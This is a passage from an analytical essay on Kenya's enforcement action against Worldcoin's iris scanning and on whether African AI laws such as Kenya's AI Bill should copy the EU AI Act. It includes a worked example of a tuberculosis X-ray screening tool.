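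In the Worldcoin case, the person in the mall had a right to refuse the scan or withdraw consent, but little means of enforcing that right against the company. The campaigners said its privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration abroad. Kenya could enforce the right, and its claim to do so did not depend on owning the servers or treating Kenyans' irises as a national resource.

The argument also limits the state. If authority to regulate comes from protecting people's data rights, a government that ignores those rights in its own ID scheme weakens its claim against a foreign company. The article strongly suggests this by setting Worldcoin against the background of the earlier dispute over Huduma Namba, but it is an inference from the argument, and the authors are not known to draw it themselves.

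*Sovereignty-as-a-service* distinguishes three meanings of digital sovereignty: state control over infrastructure and policy, the strength of a country's own digital economy, and individual self-determination. The article joins state authority to individual rights. Kenya is weakest in the economic sense, and most of the criticism of digital sovereignty applies to that sense.

Kenya did show some independence on policy. The company had argued, against a background of European guidance, that it could rely on several legal grounds for the same use of data. In September 2022 the regulator, a small agency, told the well-funded foreign company that Kenyan regulations allow only one ground for each activity, even though European regulators might read a similar law differently.

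### How far existing law reached

The case shows that, without an AI law, Kenya could still stop a project and obtain an order to delete its data. But the suspension came 26 months after the first scans and about 17 months after the regulator knew about them. An opinion piece in Techweez (2026) calls this a "verification gap" because the state had no way to detect the operation quickly and halt it before it grew. The regulator deserves some allowance, since it was less than a year old when the scanning began. Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing Data Commissioner, recalled that institutions used to answer the regulator's letters by asking "Who are you?" (allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*, 2026). She had also told the parliamentary committee that her enforcement staff could investigate but not arrest anyone.

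Other agencies had powers they didn't use. The Communications Authority told the court that it had not known about Worldcoin, and that the project was a financial service for the Central Bank and the Data Commissioner to handle. Yet a 2010 regulation required the Authority's approval before anyone used a device like the Orb, so it had grounds to stop the scans. Mwanaspoti's *Fragmented regulation is hurting Kenya's digital economy prospects* blames a fragmented system more than weak regulators and proposes a permanent council to coordinate them. A council might have settled sooner which agency was responsible, but someone would still have had to notice the scanning.

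Deletion is the hardest part to check. The court told the regulator to supervise it, and the regulator confirmed it eight months after the seven-day deadline. The regulator said in its notice that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens" (quoted in Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). An official can watch a company wipe a server but cannot easily rule out a copy in another country. Kassait said in November 2026 that legal reforms to help her office pursue cross-border cases were still unfinished. Yilma and Wodajo, writing before the notice, end their article with the difficulty of enforcing rules on processing and deletion.

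The order also covers only the biometric data the companies collected. It does not mention any AI model they trained on the images, which is a serious gap for governing AI because erasing a photograph does not change a model already trained on it.

In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Bulelani Jili (2026) questions the goal of national control, arguing from research in Kenya that projects meant to strengthen it often deepen dependence because they rely on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise. Chinese firms build much of Africa's digital infrastructure, American firms control most of the platforms, and training programmes prepare Africans for lower-paid work. Kenya can regulate within this system and still depend on foreign companies for its technology.

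His criticism applies better to building data centres or training programmers than to the Worldcoin orders. Kenya did not need a foreign partner to suspend the scans, and doing so did not make it more dependent on anyone. But it also did not give Kenya a cloud or an AI industry. Kassait made a similar point about countries that negotiate with multinationals while relying on their infrastructure, asking "what conversation can you possibly have?"

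Kenya had unusual leverage over Worldcoin because the company had to bring devices and agents into the country to scan people's eyes, and the government could close the scanning centres. If a company trained a model abroad on Kenyans' photographs from the internet, there would be no centres to close, and the Data Commissioner would have to start with the problems of evidence and jurisdiction that came last in the Worldcoin case. The rules on consent might apply just as well, but a court order would be much harder to enforce.

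The parliamentary committee did not think existing law was enough. It recommended amending the Data Protection Act, including to require full disclosure of how companies will use and store data, and passing separate legislation for new technologies. The judgment weakens the case for a new law on consent, since the court could rule on consent under the existing one, but it does little to address the committee's complaint about enforcement.

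Tools for Humanity told Mureithi that it "remains committed to addressing questions" from Kenya's regulators and investigators. It may have reason to, because the court's ban allows the companies to collect iris scans again if they register properly, carry out an adequate impact assessment and stop using Worldcoin tokens to obtain consent. By January 2026 Worldcoin had expressed interest in resuming under a revised framework, according to TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data*.

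## Why does she argue against copying the EU AI Act, and does the argument hold?

The Data Protection Act, which Kenya used against Worldcoin, follows a European model. In June 2026 Mutung'u and Kinfe Yilma, who teaches law at the University of Leeds, questioned whether African states should base their AI laws on Europe's as well. Their essay appeared first in The Conversation and later in Stuff. Because they wrote it together, none of its points can safely be credited to her alone.

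### The argument

Yilma and Mutung'u say that Africa needs AI legislation. AI can threaten individual rights, social cohesion and national security, and a statute can create regulators with real powers. But they have two concerns about the laws African governments are drafting.

One problem is enforcement. Many African countries passed data protection laws but never set up an oversight body, or set one up without giving it the resources to do its job. Some governments also failed to fund the institutions that were supposed to carry out their AI strategies. An AI law passed in these conditions could end up as aspirational as those strategies.

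The other is what they call the Europeanisation of African law through legal transplants, which are rules taken from one legal system and enacted in another. Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws drew directly on European ones, rarely with much attention to local conditions. They write that this is "perhaps" why the data protection standards work badly. Kenya's and Ethiopia's AI bills now adopt the EU's risk-based approach, which sets stricter rules for more dangerous systems.

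They say explicitly that they don't think the EU's approach is "inherently problematic". Their objection is that it assumes mature digital markets, well-resourced regulators and consumers who know their rights. Many African regulators have little capacity, data often moves informally, and many people cannot easily use the rights they have on paper. They want lawmakers to answer some questions before drafting anything:

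- How are technology companies deploying AI, and how do information and misinformation spread?
- Who benefits when governments use AI in social protection, policing or administration?
- Who controls the data that foreign companies collect from African users?
- Who bears the harm when a system gets something wrong?
- Whose interests are unprotected, such as those of people whose languages automated content moderation handles poorly?

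They think governments should seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until there is a more carefully thought-out approach. They don't say how long the moratorium should last, who would impose it or what would end it.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and specific uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the rules before they sell it. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no duties on most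 other software, such as spam filters. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems and August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the original dates may no longer apply.

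Member states also have to build the enforcement system themselves. A digest from Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2026), describes a bill that would create an AI office, an adjudication system and criminal penalties, and amend existing laws on banking, communications and competition. The bill was due for its second-stage debate in June 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force. If a rich country with established regulators needs that long, Yilma and Mutung'u are right to worry about countries with fewer regulators.

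### What Kenya and Ethiopia borrowed

Kenya's AI Bill has four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and deliberately resembles the EU Act. One of its stated aims is to align Kenya with international standards, and The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* lists the EU Act among them. But the Bill follows the Act only loosely, and some of the differences matter more than the similarities.

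| | EU AI Act | Kenya's AI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Specific uses, and AI in certain regulated products | Systems in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration |
| Checks before use | Developers assess most systems themselves; independent bodies assess some, including many medical devices | Developers and users assess the risks and the effects on human rights |
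| Regulator | National authorities, and a European AI Office for general-purpose models | An AI Commissioner, with an advisory committee |
| Highest penalty | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | KSh5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Effects on jobs | No general duty to assess job losses | Workforce impact assessment, and measures such as retraining |

The Bill's high-risk tier is much broader. Unless later regulations narrowed it, an app that forecasts crop pests would be in the same tier as software that picks out suspects for the police. The tier would also cover the formula that sets health insurance premiums, since the Bill's definition of AI includes "algorithmic systems" and its rules apply to public bodies.

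The Commissioner would inspect systems, investigate complaints, issue enforcement notices and keep a public register of high-risk systems. The president would appoint the Commissioner, with Parliament's approval, from three candidates chosen by the Public Service Commission. The ICT minister would set the risk categories on the Commissioner's recommendation, and could recommend the Commissioner's removal on grounds including incompetence. That power could make it harder for the Commissioner to investigate the government's own AI systems. The Commissioner's office could accept gifts and donations, and the funding clause does not exclude money from companies the office regulates.

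Press reports have described a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, as Ngugi did in October. Neither is in the clauses that the law firm Oraro reproduced, although the Commissioner could impose administrative fines under future regulations. The drafting also needs work, because the offences are in clause 35 but the penalties refer to offences under section 34, which only requires public bodies to comply with the law.

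The Senate committee thought the penalties were too harsh, while Onyango (2026), in *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, argues that they are too weak. He calculates that the maximum fine of KSh5 million, about US$38,000, is less than the largest AI companies earn in an hour. Both criticisms could be right, because the same flat maximum could bankrupt a startup and hardly affect a multinational. Onyango proposes fines of at least 2 per cent of revenue, with a separate cap for small firms, which would deal with both problems. This change would bring the Bill's penalties closer to the EU Act's and make them fit Kenya better.

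Ethiopia's draft AI Development and Regulation Proclamation of 2025 is also largely similar to the EU Act, according to Yilma and Wodajo. The draft bans certain systems, sets criminal penalties and gives regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute. Under a 2022 regulation, the Institute also develops and sells AI products, drafts AI policy and helps the police with AI-enabled crime. It would therefore regulate private companies while selling its own products. The EU Act requires member states to keep their AI regulators independent and impartial, so this problem comes from Ethiopia's own institutional design.

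### The African Union's strategy

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, which could in theory have given African governments a common approach. Yilma and Wodajo argue that the Union's leadership mainly wanted a shared African position for negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, not a framework for regulation. Most of the text was written in a rush between April and July of that year. They think the strategy leaves member states to find their own models and even directs them to foreign ones. It lists the EU AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as examples of best practice, although Canada had not passed its act and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation.

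A drafter in Nairobi or Addis Ababa who wanted a complete AI statute to work from had few options besides the EU AI Act. That explains the borrowing better than a wish to look modern does.

Basing AI law on local priorities also has risks. Ugwumba (2026) argues that African governments organise AI governance around "development", a concept that cannot serve as a basis for regulation and lets companies help write the rules that govern them. If he is right, a law designed around African aims can still serve foreign companies.

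### A tuberculosis screening tool

Yilma and Mutung'u mention that Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis (TB) and cervical cancer. Suppose a public hospital in Kenya wants software that scores chest X-rays and sends anyone above a certain score for a sputum test. It screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB. If the software catches 90 per cent of TB cases and clears 70 per cent of people without TB, it will find 90 patients, miss 10 and send 2,970 people without TB for a sputum test. These numbers are illustrative, but any such tool involves a trade-off between missed cases and unnecessary tests.

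Under the Bill, the software would be high-risk because it is used in healthcare. The hospital and the developer would have to:

- assess the risks and the effects on human rights before using it, and take steps to reduce the risks;
- carry out a data protection impact assessment where the Data Protection Act requires one;
- make the software's decisions traceable and explainable, and let a qualified person override them;
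- tell patients what the software is for, what its limits are, how much of the decision is automated and what has been done about bias;
- keep records of the training data, inputs, outputs and performance for at least five years.

The developer would also file annual reports, and the Commissioner would review the assessments because the hospital is public. Using the software without the risk assessment could bring the maximum penalty. Failing to inform patients could bring a fine of up to KSh1 million, six months in prison, or both.

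Patients would gain information and a better chance of having a person check the result. But the Bill sets no minimum accuracy, and does not say the hospital must wait for the Commissioner's review before it starts screening. A Kenyan company that adapted a foreign model and never had the training data might also be unable to keep the required records. In the EU, an independent body would normally have to assess software like this before it went on sale. For these patients, the Bill borrows too little from Europe, although Kenya would need qualified assessors before it could borrow more. Onyango suggests the Kenya Accreditation Service could accredit them.

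The essay's questions are for lawmakers, so they would not impose any duties on the hospital directly, but they could lead to a better law. Lawmakers who asked whose interests are unprotected would consider people with HIV, whose TB can look different on an X-ray, and see a reason to test the software on Kenyan patients first. TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* makes a similar case for compulsory local validation. Asking who controls the data would show whether the developer could keep the X-rays to train other products. Asking who bears the harm would mean deciding who compensates the 10 people whose TB the software missed. The Bill leaves that decision largely to future ethical guidelines.

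A moratorium would stop the hospital from using the software. If a radiologist could read the X-rays promptly, patients might lose very little, and they would avoid the risk of an untested product. If nobody was available to read them, some of the 90 people the software would have found would go home with an untreated infectious disease. The World Health Organization has recommended this type of software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 and over, but a general ban would treat it like a product with no supporting evidence. Yilma and Mutung'u do not discuss this drawback. A narrower moratorium could exempt tools with good clinical evidence and allow supervised trials of the rest, and their wording would allow this.

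### Alignment, timing and local fit

Onyango, a professor at Strathmore University's business school, compared the Bill with nine international benchmarks, found strong alignment overall, and sees this as a strength. One practical argument for alignment is that a Kenyan company that sells AI in Europe has to meet the EU's rules anyway. A report summarised by iAfrica estimates the initial cost of complying with the EU Act at €193,000 to €330,000, and a very different Kenyan law could add to that. But his comparison measures how closely the Bill resembles other documents, which is little evidence of whether a Kenyan regulator could enforce it.

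His position is closer to Yilma and Mutung'u's than it first appears. He wants seven amendments to the Bill. One would require AI systems to perform fairly in Kiswahili, English and county languages, and another would extend the law to foreign systems that affect people in Kenya. Both address the essay's questions about language and foreign companies while keeping the Bill's risk tiers, so a law can align with the EU Act and still fit Kenya.

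The disagreement is more about time. Onyango estimates that the amendments would take three to six months, while a full redraft would take at least 18 to 24 months and leave AI unregulated in the meantime. The Senate committee's recommendation to wait for a national policy, which Whitehead reported in December, makes a long delay more likely.

Other critics think Kenya is regulating too early. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warns that a university student with a small digital project could get caught in rules designed for billion-dollar companies. The Bill's clauses partly support this warning. They exclude people who only use AI for personal purposes, but a student who released an app would have to make the disclosures, and an app for farmers could count as high-risk. A critic quoted by The Standard says the Bill has penalties but does nothing to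 encourage innovation. That goes too far, since the Bill provides for sandboxes that prioritise products serving national needs, though it offers developers no funding.

An unsigned commentary from CIPIT, Mutung'u's own centre, comes closest to the essay's argument. It concludes that the Bill's grounding in how Kenyans actually use AI, and in the harms they have experienced, is underdeveloped. The Bill has no clear criteria for sorting existing Kenyan systems into its tiers, and the only specific AI harm among its offences is synthetic media. The commentary also raises the possibility that the Data Protection Commissioner's office could oversee AI instead of a new regulator. It treats the Bill as one step in a longer process and does not propose a moratorium.

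Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, suggests more broadly that the Bill addresses the harm AI can do to individuals but overlooks its effects on Kenya as a whole. The essay's question about who controls African data raises the same issue, and sorting systems by risk does not answer it. For example, a TB tool could be accurate and fully compliant while all the profit from Kenyan X-rays went abroad.

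### Is weak enforcement a problem with borrowed laws?

Yilma and Mutung'u are concerned about both borrowing and weak enforcement, but weak enforcement is not good evidence against borrowing because they don't compare borrowed laws with home-grown ones. The available examples suggest that home-grown plans are also hard to put into practice. The African Union adopted its own convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, and Yilma and Wodajo criticise member states for leaving it unratified for years. Kenya's AI strategy needs an estimated KSh152 billion (about US$1.2 billion) over five years, but Capital FM Kenya found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget.

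The record on data protection is also better than the essay implies. About 45 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have working authorities, up from fewer than 10 in 2015, according to the report that iAfrica summarised. A working authority can still be short of staff and money, so the essay's point about resources stands. But Kenya's authority did use a European-style law to stop Worldcoin, although slowly.

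Borrowing a law causes problems when the law depends on institutions that the borrowing country lacks. The EU Act relies on technical standards, independent assessors and national regulators. Kenya's Bill copies the Act's risk tiers but gives most public oversight to one new office. This is the strongest version of the essay's argument, and it would be a reason to change the Bill even if its ideas hadn't come from Europe.

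A moratorium would need enforcement too. Someone would have to define high-risk AI, probably with categories much like the EU's, and then find out who was using it. In some ways this would be easier than enforcing the Bill, because checking whether a hospital uses a program is simpler than judging whether its risk assessment is sound. The health ministry could also tell public hospitals not to buy certain tools, without waiting for a new regulator. A court might act even sooner. Kenyan judges have already halted digital ID schemes, and iAfrica reports that in February 2026 the High Court issued an order on an urgent petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI.

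But the ministry would have the most control over tools that hospitals buy openly, such as the TB software, and very little over a clinician who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis on a personal phone. A broad moratorium could therefore stop some of the better-tested uses of AI in healthcare while the least supervised ones continue.
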